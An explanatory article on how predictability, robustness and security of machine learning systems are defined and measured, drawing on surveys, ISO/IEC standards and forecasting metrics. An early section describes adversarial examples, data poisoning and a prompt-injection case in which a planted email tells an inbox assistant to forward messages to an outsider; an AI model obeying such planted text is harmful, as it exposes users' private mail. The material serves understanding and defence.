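# Predictability, Robustness and Security in Machine Learning Systems

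## What do predictability, robustness and security mean?

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Three properties of such software matter when mistakes would be serious. Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information, can say in advance what a system will do or whether it will succeed. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by design. Security is the protection of the whole system against an adversary with particular goals, knowledge and access. In everyday speech, all three can mean roughly that a system is reliable, and quite a few technical authors also blur the distinctions.

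A road-sign classifier in a car takes an image from a camera and returns the name of the sign in it, such as stop, give way or 50 km/h. An engineer deciding whether to let its output control the brakes has to ask whether anyone can say in advance when it will err (predictability), whether it still works in fog (robustness), and whether someone can deliberately cause it to err (security). A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

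### How a trained model turns an image into a label

For a computer, an image is a long list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The model is a formula that turns this list into an answer using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write the model as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. During training, a learning algorithm compares the model's answers with the labels people have given to a set of images, and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. Engineers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. After that they usually freeze θ and start using the model, a phase called inference. For each new image the model returns a probability for every class of sign,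 perhaps 0.93 for "stop" and 0.04 for "give way", and the car's software picks the class with the highest probability.

No one writes down what a stop sign is in this procedure. This lets the method work on problems too messy for rules, but it also means no one can tell from θ what the model will do with a new image.

Accuracy is an average, and it carries over to the road only if the images there come from the same distribution as the test images, meaning the same mix of kinds in the same proportions. If the test images were all sunny and the town is foggy, that condition fails, which is called distribution shift. Papernot and colleagues point out a less obvious problem. Because accuracy averages over likely inputs, a model can be wrong on very unlikely ones with almost no effect on its score. In the extreme case, it could reach 100 per cent while misclassifying many inputs that have zero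 probability of turning up by chance. An ordinary driver will never meet those inputs, but an attacker can look for them.

### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration may be a faint pattern across a whole image that a person would not notice, or a few stickers on a stop sign. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small pixel changes raise the wrong label's score, apply them, and repeat until "50 km/h" scores higher than "stop". An attacker without a copy can submit images and use the model's answers to choose further changes.

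Language models take text and produce text, which exposes them to an attack called prompt injection. Companies build assistants on these models by combining the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents or web pages the task needs into one stretch of text. An attacker can add text written as an instruction, either by typing it in or by planting it in a page or email that the assistant will process later. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox when one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Training can teach the model to treat the developer's words and the emails differently, but nothing in the model's formula enforces the difference, and the model may produce the forwarding command.

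An adversarial image of a stop sign still has a correct label, so a classifier's output can be checked against it. After a prompt injection, the model may respond competently to the instruction, but the instruction came from the wrong person. The damage depends on the software around the model. An assistant that can only display text might show the user a strange summary, while one that can send mail could send the user's messages to an attacker.

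### Robustness relates a model to a set of changes

Robustness has no value until someone names the changes. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers on finding faults in machine learning systems, build this into their definition. They write E(S) for the correctness of a system S, which is the probability that its answer on future data matches the truth. They write δ(S) for the same system after some disturbance to its data, its learning program or the software framework beneath it. Robustness is then the difference:

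r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

A hypothetical classifier that correctly identifies 98 per cent of road signs in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog has an r of 0.18 with respect to fog, and a smaller r is better. Its r would differ for snow, a scratched lens or a handful of altered pixels, and there is no rule for calculating one value from another. Because r measures the drop in accuracy rather than accuracy itself, a classifier that is right 40 per cent of the time in any weather has an r of zero, even though it would be unsafe to use in a car.

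For deliberate changes, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter idea, local adversarial robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives every altered input x′ within that distance the same label as x. The distance can be the number of pixels that differ, the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers. The definition doesn't require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels a particular image of a stop sign "give way", and keeps that label for every altered image within δ, is locally robust at that image.

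The property also cannot hold at every possible image, because a model that uses more than one label has a boundary between them, and two nearly identical images can lie on opposite sides of it. The survey's global version therefore limits how much the model's output may change between any two nearby inputs.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses "global" differently. It defines a globally robust system as one that performs its intended function when the inputs are abnormal or unknown, and a locally robust system as one that gives equivalent responses to similar inputs. By these definitions, fog tests global robustness and pixel changes test local robustness. Because the term has more than one meaning, two suppliers who both claim "global robustness" may have tested different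 things.

The main international vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its definitions also appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the committee responsible for the standard. Both define robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Taken literally, this excludes every camera-based system, because mud on the lens can degrade performance. The definition is usable only when someone specifies the circumstances, which the committee does in part elsewhere. An earlier ISO/IEC report on neural networks uses the same definition, and a note there explains that the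 report deals mainly with changes in input data, although the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines a narrower term, stability, as the ability to produce invariant output under *specified* perturbations of the input. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' local robustness and has the same gap, since an output can be invariant and wrong.

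### Security relates a whole system to an adversary

A claim that a classifier is secure is also incomplete without a description of the attacker. Papernot and colleagues hold that security is always relative to the goals and capabilities of the adversary that the designers meant to withstand. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Attackers' goals can be grouped into three long-standing categories from computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attack on confidentiality extracts the model, which may be worth a lot of money, or its training data, which may be private. An attack on integrity makes the system produce an output the attacker chose, such as classifying an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attack on availability keeps the system from giving useful answers.

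Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the model's parameters, its structure or some of its training data, to black-box access, where they can only probe the model. Papernot and colleagues give the example of software that watches a computer network for intruders. An insider who can inspect its detection model is a strictly stronger opponent than an eavesdropper who has only records of the traffic.

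Attackers also differ in when they can act. In data poisoning, someone with access to the training images adds mislabelled ones and so changes the model before it reaches a car. An attacker who only has access later can only manipulate the inputs to the finished model.

Predictability, robustness and security concern the whole system, not only the model. In a self-driving car, a camera collects an image, software converts it into numbers, the model outputs "stop sign", and another component applies the brakes. Papernot and colleagues treat this whole chain as the attack surface, the set of places where an adversary can interfere. An attacker could put stickers on the sign or alter the message on its way from the model to the brakes. In the second case, the car can drive through the junction even if the model is robust and always right.

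Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey of machine learning testing. They define security as resilience against harm that comes from manipulating machine learning components or accessing them illegally. They write that low robustness is "just one cause of security vulnerabilities" and give model stealing, in which an attacker extracts a copy of the model, as another. Their survey covers only the security problems that come from low robustness, and it treats the two subjects together. That limit is sensible for a survey of testing methods, but a reader who starts there could easily conclude that security and robustness are the same thing. Delseny and colleagues instead list robustness among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning and leave cybersecurity out of scope.

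Published definitions of security can leave out attacks that plainly belong under it. The definition that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists, taken from an older software quality standard, concerns whether people and other systems get only the access to data that they are authorised to have. It does not cover the best-known attack on a road-sign classifier, which is to put stickers on the sign. The sign stands in public and the camera photographs it as designed, so nobody gains unauthorised access to data.

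*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) has the opposite problem. It collects definitions for the terms that an international panel of experts ranked highest among issues of trust in autonomous systems, and describes AI security as preventing, identifying and neutralising adversarial attacks that cause deficiencies in a system's performance. This definition covers the stickers, but does not obviously cover the theft of a model that still works perfectly for its owner. Covering both requires a definition in terms of the whole system and an adversary with stated aims.

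### Predictability relates a system to an observer

Some people may easily predict whether the classifier will misread the next sign, while others cannot predict it at all. Its developers, with months of test results, may know that it fails on faded signs in low sun. The driver does not know this, and a regulator knows it only if the developers have shared the results. An attacker who has just put stickers on the sign to fool the classifier can predict the next error better than any of them. A claim about predictability therefore needs to specify who is predicting and what they know.

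ISO/IEC 22989 comes close to this by defining predictability as the "property of an AI system that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted the wording from an earlier technical report, which also referred to the people making the assumptions, in that case individuals, owners and operators judging how a system handles personal data. However, the phrase "property of an AI system" suggests one fixed quantity that every stakeholder shares, and the definition does not account for what each of them has been told.

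*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a fuller framework, an "ecosystem" of problem instances, systems, users and outputs in which the behaviour of both systems and users is a source of chance. In its worked example, the expected validity, roughly the chance of an acceptable result, is 62.5 per cent (five successes in eight) for each of several systems. Two road-sign classifiers could each read five signs in eight correctly, but one might misread exactly the three signs in fog while the other misreads three signs with nothing visible in common. A driver who can see the weather would know when to distrust the first classifier but not the second. Researchers measure this difference by scoring the best available forecaster of a system's successes, as "How is predictability measured, and from whose point of view?" explains.

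Observers may also want to forecast different things. Doyle and colleagues associate predictability with the question "what will the system do?". For many purposes, an observer only needs to know whether the system will succeed, which can be far easier to predict. A spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines users' own sense of predictability, a separate concept, as the degree to which a user *feels* able to predict a system's behaviour. Twenty online workers described what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without being prompted. Another 20 described what it means to feel that you can predict such a system. One answer was that the system follows rules, so a given input should always produce the same output.

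Consistency is how far a system gives the same result when someone repeats the same task. It helps a forecaster only to a limited extent. A road-sign classifier that is no longer being trained will normally return the same label every time it sees the same image, but nobody can infer from this how it will label a different one. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), an analysis of who has to prove what when an AI system causes harm, argues that static systems are unpredictable too, although unpredictability is often attributed to systems that keep learning in use.

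### Where published definitions run together

Doyle and colleagues describe a robust model as one that "should behave as expected" under likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions. If "expected" means "as the specification requires", the phrase describes robustness, but if it means "as people forecast", it describes predictability. For example, a classifier whose engineers know that it fails in fog behaves as they forecast when it does so, but it is not robust. The entry on predictability in the same nomenclature avoids this confusion by separating predictability from reliability, on the ground that failing could itself be predictable.

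According to the glossary of the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, the more reliable a system is, the more predictable its behaviour, and a system is reliable only if it succeeds more often than not. The link between reliability and predictability is correct for an observer who knows only the success rate, since 99 successes in 100 are a safer bet than 51. It no longer holds once the observer knows more. For example, someone who can see the weather can perfectly predict the results of a classifier that fails only in fog and succeeds five times in eight, but nobody could do the same for a system with a higher success rate and scattered errors.

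Reliability has the most variable meaning of these terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and gives reliability, robustness, explainability and predictability a subclause each. ISO/IEC 25059 instead makes robustness one of five components of reliability, along with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC proposal for a new standard, describes both classifications and adds that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is correct, safe, secure or robust. The proposed assessment would estimate how long a system will run without failure under given conditions. A certificate of reliability might therefore cover robustness or leave it out, depending on which document the assessor followed. It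 is safest to use reliability as an umbrella term for dependable operation, and to name the specific property whenever a decision depends on it.

The vocabulary is also still changing. ISO and IEC are adding terms for generative AI, which produces text and images, in an amendment, *Information technology* (2025), listed for publication in March 2027.

Accuracy, explainability and safety are related to predictability, robustness and security but distinct from them. Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a particular dataset, so it doesn't show how a system will perform under changed conditions or attack, or which outputs will be wrong. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. It concerns why the system produced an output, whereas predictability concerns what anyone could have said about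 the output beforehand. Safety, which the committee's list defines as freedom from intolerable risk, depends on the consequences of errors, so a classifier that often misreads parking signs may be safe, while one that misreads a single stop sign may not be.

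## How is predictability measured, and from whose point of view?

To measure how predictable a system is, someone has to make forecasts and score them against what happens. The score depends on what the forecasts are about and on what the forecaster knows. Lexin Zhou and colleagues include both in a formula in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. The formula gives a common scale for comparing forecasts from a driver, a developer, a second AI model and the system's own stated confidence.

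### Forecasting success is a separate task

Zhou and colleagues use self-driving cars as their running example. They call the car's own task, taking a passenger to an address, the base problem. Estimating whether the car will get there safely is the "alt" (alternative) problem. The car's software works from its sensors, while a forecaster can also use the weather report, the shape of the route or the record of other cars on the same road.

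The forecaster may be a person or a second piece of software, known as an assessor. Developers train an assessor like any other model, on past journeys labelled 1 for safe arrival or 0 for failure. The assessor doesn't need to be able to drive or predict what the car will do at each junction.

Predicting whether a system will get a task right is often easier than doing the task, but not always. Zhou and colleagues also describe a program that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments, where 15 per cent of complaints belong to department four. If a program sends every complaint to department four, its outputs are easy to predict. But to predict whether it is right about a particular complaint, someone has to work out where that complaint belongs, which is the original task. Simple rules make a system's outputs easy to predict, but not necessarily its mistakes.

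### The unpredictability score

Slightly simplified, the formula is:

Q = min over f in F_b of E[ L( f(i, s, u), v ) ]

- i, s and u are an instance of the task, a system and a user: one journey, one car and one passenger.
- v is the result, called validity. In the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- f is a forecaster. It takes i, s and u and returns a probability of success.
- F_b is the family of forecasters that someone can build and run within a budget b, which might limit computing time, data or the number of features.
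- L is the loss, a penalty for the gap between the forecast and the result.
- E[ ] is the average over all the cases the system meets, and over any randomness in how each turns out.
- "min" picks the forecaster in the family with the lowest average loss.

Q is therefore the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work, and lower means more predictable.

A common choice for L is the squared difference between forecast and result, whose average is the Brier score. If a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast for heads is 0.7. The loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when heads comes up and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when tails comes up, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming more certainty raises the average loss, to 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.9. Zhou and colleagues therefore require a "proper" scoring rule, one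 under which the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. Logarithmic loss is also proper, but under it the best forecast for the same coin has an average loss of about 0.61, so values of Q can be compared only if they use the same rule.

For any event with probability p, the best possible Brier loss is p(1 − p). In Zhou and colleagues' example, six self-driving cars, A to F, all have a 62.5 per cent success rate. A forecaster who knows only that rate has a Brier loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, on each car.

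Q differs between the cars once the forecaster can see how winding and how foggy each route is. Car A's success depends mostly on the bends and car B's mostly on the fog, so a forecaster with a budget of one feature can predict either car well. The success of cars C and D depends on both features, so predicting them well takes a budget of two. The failures of cars E and F follow no pattern that a small model of bends and fog can capture, and there may be no pattern at all. The same car can also have different values of Q for forecasters with different budgets.

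A car that never arrives is perfectly predictable, because a forecaster that always returns 0 has zero loss. A car that always arrives also has an unpredictability, Q, of zero. Because a low Q doesn't show that a system is good, Zhou and colleagues always weigh Q against expected validity, the average of v.

Q also falls as the success rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent, which can make a system look more predictable than it is. If a system works 99 per cent of the time and fails purely at random, Q is only 0.0099, even though nobody can foresee any of the failures. It is fairer to compare Q with p(1 − p), the loss of someone who knows only the success rate p. For this system the two are equal, so no forecaster can do better than that person.

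Zhou and colleagues' table for the complaint sorter uses a second measure, the probability that the best forecaster correctly anticipates success or failure. Some of its values are too low because they overlook a forecaster who always expects failure. The table gives 0.20 for a program that picks a department at random, but such a program is wrong four times in five, so this forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time. It gives 0.70 for the program that sends everything to department four, for which the same forecaster is right 85 per cent of the time. The table correctly gives 1 both for a program that is always right and for one that is always wrong.

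### Chance and ignorance

Even the best forecaster can have a loss above zero, for two reasons. Some outcomes are random in themselves, so no further information would help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Other outcomes look random only because the forecaster lacks data or a good enough model, which is epistemic uncertainty. The coin's loss of 0.21 is entirely aleatoric. If a car fails only in fog and succeeds on 62.5 per cent of journeys, a forecaster who can't see the weather has a loss of 0.234, all of it epistemic.

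If nothing in a system or its surroundings is random, the loss can in principle approach zero with enough data and computing power, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the perfect forecaster would be intractable in practice. A road-sign classifier with frozen parameters comes close to this case. Many products built on language models don't, because they generate text partly at random, so they can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next.

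Repeating the same task gives an estimate of how much of its outcome is due to chance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step jobs such as modifying code or managing a database. They run each task several times, find the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. They call the result outcome consistency. It is 1 if every task always ends the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Since p(1 − p) = (1 − (2p − 1)²)/4, an outcome consistency of C corresponds to a Brier loss of (1 − C)/4. This is the lowest loss a forecaster could expect if they knew everything about the tasks except how the random choices will fall. With a 70 per cent success rate on every task, C is 0.16 and the lowest loss is 0.21, the same as for a coin that lands heads 70 per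 cent of the time. Estimates of this loss from a few runs are too low on average, by about a fifth with five runs.

Testing any forecaster in a family gives an upper limit on Q, because the best one in the family can't do worse. Zhou and colleagues tested forecasters on navigation tasks from the Animal AI Olympics, a competition for AI agents. Always betting on the more common result with full certainty gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast lowered it to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate lowered it to 0.176. An assessor that also had all the features of each task reached 0.148, while one with only three of them (the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis) reached 0.154. Most of the initial loss came from missing information, and a few facts were enough to remove it. We can't tell from these scores alone how much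 of the remaining 0.148 is due to chance.

Failing to predict a system never proves that it is unpredictable, because a better forecaster may exist. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a system is predictable. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone might keep changing the input features, or the definition of success, until predictability appears. Choosing both before looking at the results removes that risk.

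### The validity envelope

Nobody needs a car to work everywhere if its passengers know where it works. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a forecaster expects a system to succeed its validity envelope. Formally, it is the largest subset 𝓔′ of the cases a system meets for which two conditions hold:

V(f, 𝓔′) ≥ ω and E over 𝓔′ [ L( f(i, s, u), v ) ] ≤ σ

Here V is the average success rate, ω is the lowest acceptable success rate, and σ is the highest acceptable loss. The success rate in the first condition comes from the forecaster's own estimates, so an overconfident forecaster could easily meet that condition. The second condition compares those estimates with real results.

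Both conditions are averages, so the envelope can include journeys that are likely to fail. Suppose a car makes 800 journeys in clear weather and 200 in fog, and succeeds on 99 per cent of the clear ones and 20 per cent of the foggy ones. Set ω at 0.95 and σ at 0.02, and assume that the forecaster knows the true rates. The clear journeys easily meet both conditions. But because the definition requires the *largest* subset, the envelope can also include 42 foggy journeys before the average success rate drops below 0.95, even though the passenger on each of them has an 80 per cent chance of not arriving safely.

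A rule that rejects each case whose own forecast falls below a threshold doesn't have this problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a team that used such a rule when four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, converted messy data into tidy formats. An assessor estimated the chance of success for each item, and the rule rejected any item with a chance below 1 per cent. This removed 46 per cent of the failures and 1.5 per cent of the correct answers, which raised the share of correct answers among the remaining items from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent.

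Considering where each system succeeds can change which one is preferable. In the Animal AI Olympics, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than its rival Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be the better choice. That depends on how much harm declining a task does compared with failing unexpectedly, which neither Q nor the success rate takes into account.

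### Outputs, mistakes and failure rates

Besides success, a forecaster might try to predict the exact output, the kind of mistake, or how often mistakes occur.

The exact output is usually the hardest thing to predict. Zhou and colleagues rate the reducible part of the uncertainty as "hard" to remove when predicting an AI system's behaviour, "very hard" when predicting the behaviour of the whole environment, and potentially removable when predicting success. Some randomness remains in all three cases; on the road, for example, another driver can always swerve. Sometimes users want a surprising output. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for something original, but it still needs to know whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offending the audience.

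Measuring only success, however, can leave out outcomes that matter. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. They consider whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome at the time of deployment, regardless of whether it follows logically from how the system works. They argue that even a system designed and developed without errors can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee.

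One such case would be a delivery robot that obeys every rule it was given but reaches the right address by crossing someone's garden. If v is 1 whenever the parcel arrives, a forecaster who expected success gets a perfect score, even though the route surprises the garden's owner. Zhou and colleagues' framework can handle this, because v can stand for safety, fairness or anything else measurable, but only if whoever chooses v anticipates such routes. Taddeo and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on that foresight, but it sets a target that is harder to score.

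Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate treats a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike. A forecaster can instead give a probability for each kind of failure, and proper scoring rules can evaluate those forecasts too. Content filters already forecast one kind of failure when they estimate from a user's request whether a model's answer will break a safety policy.

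Failure rates are often the easiest thing to predict. Each toss of the 70/30 coin has a Brier loss of 0.21, but in 1,000 independent tosses the number of heads will nearly always fall between 670 and 730. An insurer could price cover for a fleet of cars this way without knowing which one will crash, but a passenger would learn very little about their own car. The calculation depends on failures being independent. If a single software update can make every car fail on the same day, the fleet's failure rate becomes hard to forecast too. A rate can also be calculated from forecasts for single cases, but not the other way around.

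Arms control raises the same question of what to forecast. In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study of predictability in autonomous weapons and other military AI. Its press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), noted "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand, and asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use". This makes the requirement depend on the use as well as the weapon, as the i in Zhou and colleagues' formula does.

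*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* briefly summarizes a study that examines predictability and understandability before, during and after a system's use. A commander planning a mission has test results, while an operator during the mission can also see the terrain, so their forecasts of the system's behaviour could deserve different scores. The study's five recommendations include a common taxonomy of predictability and standard metrics for grading it, neither of which existed in an agreed form in 2020.

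### Who makes the forecast

Different observers belong to different families F_b, because they have different information and different means of using it.

| Forecaster | What it can use | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the surroundings, past experience with the system | Test results and training data |
| Developer | Test results, training data, the model's parameters | The conditions of each particular use |
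| Outside model | Records of past successes and failures, measured features of the task | Anything nobody recorded |
| Attacker | Knowledge of which inputs are altered, and how | A view of everyone else's inputs |
| The system itself | The probabilities behind its own answers | Other systems' results on similar tasks |

Users predict how well AI will perform less accurately than their information allows. Zhou and colleagues describe two online experiments and one field test with a parenting chatbot by Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked people to forecast an AI system's success. Participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than answering 50 per cent every time, while a calibrated forecaster scored 0.15. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. They lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they found easy, and trusted it too much after one success on a hard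 question. Zhou and colleagues also report that people's ratings of a question's difficulty predict well whether a language model will answer it correctly, but that people make poor use of those ratings when they look for errors.

*Perceived System Predictability* divides users' feeling that they can predict a system into epistemic, aleatory and effective predictability, which partly overlap. The first two names follow the distinction between uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance. In statistics, total variance is the sum of its epistemic and aleatory parts, but effective predictability isn't the sum of the other two, because it also contains information that neither of them does. A questionnaire based on these three types measures users' perceptions, so someone who scores high on it could still have a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always giving a yes-or-no outcome a 50%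 chance.

Researchers have found that a language model's test loss, its average error in predicting text, falls steadily as computing power, data and the number of parameters grow. Developers can therefore estimate a planned model's average performance before training it, but users cannot tell from that estimate whether the model can answer a particular question.

Attackers can use other people's forecasts as well as choose inputs that make their own come true. Zhou and colleagues note that applying a forecaster to a large set of inputs can identify worst cases. A developer would do this to find and avoid dangerous conditions, but an attacker with a copy of the same forecaster could do it to find and cause them. "Do adversarial attacks make a system's behaviour harder to predict?" examines how attacks affect everyone else's loss.

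### The system's own confidence

Many machine learning systems report a confidence with each answer, and one widespread approach uses this confidence to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. They collect a confidence c between 0 and 1 and a result y of 0 or 1 for each of N tasks, and use three scores to measure how well the confidences match the results.

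Calibration asks whether stated confidence agrees with the actual rate of success, so that tasks with a confidence of 80 per cent succeed 80 per cent of the time. The calculation sorts tasks into bins by confidence. For each bin b, with n_b tasks, it takes the gap between the average result ȳ_b and the average confidence c̄_b, and then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

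Discrimination, also known as AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. A value of 1 means that confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, and random confidence would give 0.5. The Brier loss, (1/N) Σ (c − y)², combines calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error and the Brier loss each from 1 so that higher is better.

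An agent can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, succeeding at eight and failing at two. One gives a confidence of 0.80 every time, and the other gives 0.65 when it will succeed and 0.55 when it will fail.

| | Flat agent | Timid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.39 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier loss | 0.1600 | 0.1585 |

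The flat agent is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives 80 per cent, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which two answers to check. The timid agent understates its chances badly, yet anyone who learns that 0.65 means success and 0.55 means failure can spot both failures in advance. Rescaling its numbers would bring the Brier loss down to zero, and no rescaling can help the flat agent. Their Brier losses are almost identical, so that score alone can't reveal which agent has which fault. (The flat agent gets 0.5 under the usual convention that a tie counts as half. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives ties nothing, and would give it 0.)

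Assessors with nearly equal discrimination can also differ in calibration on real data. Zhou and colleagues compare assessors that forecast the results of 15 language models on 20 benchmarks. One used ratings of how much each question demands each of 18 abilities, and another was a language model fine-tuned for the task. Their average discrimination was 0.839 and 0.840, but their calibration errors were 0.011 and 0.043, respectively.

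Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier-based score alone as their overall measure of predictability. An agent that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that an agent is three-quarters predictable. They also describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, which is only partly true of this one. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 scores about 0.95, while one that succeeds half the time and always gives 0.5 scores 0.75, although neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks will fail. The section "How predictable are systems that nobody is attacking?" gives the scores of current agents.

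A system may also be predictable even if its self-confidence scores poorly, because that score evaluates only the system as a forecaster, while Q is the loss of the best forecaster in a family. In a comparison on the data-tidying tasks from Zhou and colleagues' sources, the self-estimates of all four GPT-3 models were slightly better than the outside assessor's estimates, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest model. But the assessor could be used to reject a task before anyone paid to run the model, whereas the self-estimate came only with the answer.

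Zhou and colleagues see other drawbacks in self-estimates. General-purpose systems assign probabilities to single words or actions, which are a poor guide to whether a whole task will succeed. Training a system both to perform and to rate itself can also make the two goals conflict, and further training on human preferences has made some language models markedly worse calibrated.

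## Can a system have one of the three properties without the others?

A system can have any one of the three properties without the others, and eight combinations are possible in all. Predictability depends on an observer, robustness on a set of changes, and security on an attacker. In the examples below, a system is predictable if its operator can tell in advance which answers will be right. It is robust if ordinary variations in its task barely lower its accuracy, and secure if stealing, corrupting or steering it would take an outsider more effort than it is worth.

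| Predictable | Robust | Secure | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A program that separates black bolts from white washers, on a factory machine with no network connection |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same program, with its training images on a server that anyone can edit |
| Yes | No | Yes | An X-ray reader that does badly on images from one make of scanner, on a hospital's closed network |
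| Yes | No | No | A road-sign reader that misreads any sign with a sticker on it, in a car with no other check |
| No | Yes | Yes | A cheque reader that gets 80 per cent of amounts right with any pen or paper and errs without pattern, with a clerk confirming each amount |
| No | Yes | No | The same cheque reader, after a break-in exposes its parameters and the customers' cheques |
| No | No | Yes | A fraud detector that small changes to a payment can fool, behind account checks, query limits and human review |
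| No | No | No | Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 |

Only Tay is a real system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recounts that Tay kept learning from Twitter users as it ran, and that those users got it to post racist messages. The cheque reader appears twice because a break-in at the bank can put customers' data up for sale without changing how the model reads cheques or how accurate it is.

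### Predictable but not robust

Suppose the X-ray reader is right on 98 per cent of images from one make of scanner and 50 per cent from another, and that 30 per cent of images come from the second make. Its overall accuracy is 83.6 per cent, which is poor. But the hospital can send every image from the second make to a radiologist and use the reader for the rest, where it is 98 per cent accurate.

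Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability can make a non-robust system useful if someone can anticipate the conditions in which it works (its validity envelope). They consider robustness across all inputs, users and contexts very hard to achieve and not always necessary.

The hospital's solution works only if staff know the make of scanner before the reader runs and a radiologist has time to spare. A car that meets fog halfway over a mountain pass has no such fallback and still has to get its passengers down. The solution also works only if nobody wants the reader to fail. The sign reader's failures are just as easy to foresee, but any passer-by can cause one by putting a sticker on a sign.

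### Robust or secure but not predictable

The cheque reader is perfectly robust to changes of pen and paper, because it is right 80 per cent of the time with all of them. If its errors have no pattern, no forecaster can achieve a Brier loss below 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Systems that are robust but unpredictable become rarer as accuracy rises, because a high success rate is enough to make the unpredictability score low.

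The definitions allow this case, but there is little evidence of it in real products. Zhou and colleagues' cars E and F, whose failures follow no simple pattern, are illustrations, and the papers on robustness and security discussed below don't measure how accurately people forecast a system's behavior. A secure system can also be unpredictable by design, since some defenders add randomness to frustrate attackers (see "Can making a system less predictable make it more secure?").

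### Robust but not secure

A robust model can be part of an insecure system. Raff and colleagues review an incident in which a face-recognition service's badly configured web server let anyone obtain its training data and code. The data would have been exposed even if the model had resisted every altered photograph. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping the original data on machines with no internet connection and returning only "match" or "no match" to each query.

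The bolt sorter has a related weakness. Someone who can edit its training data can swap the labels and corrupt the next version, even if the current one copes well with dust and scratches. Without changing the learning method, Raff and colleagues propose cryptographically signing each pair of image and label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature.

A model can also be robust to the wrong changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the assumptions behind defences against adversarial examples. They counted well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may alter it only within a fixed small distance, usually so that a person would hardly notice.

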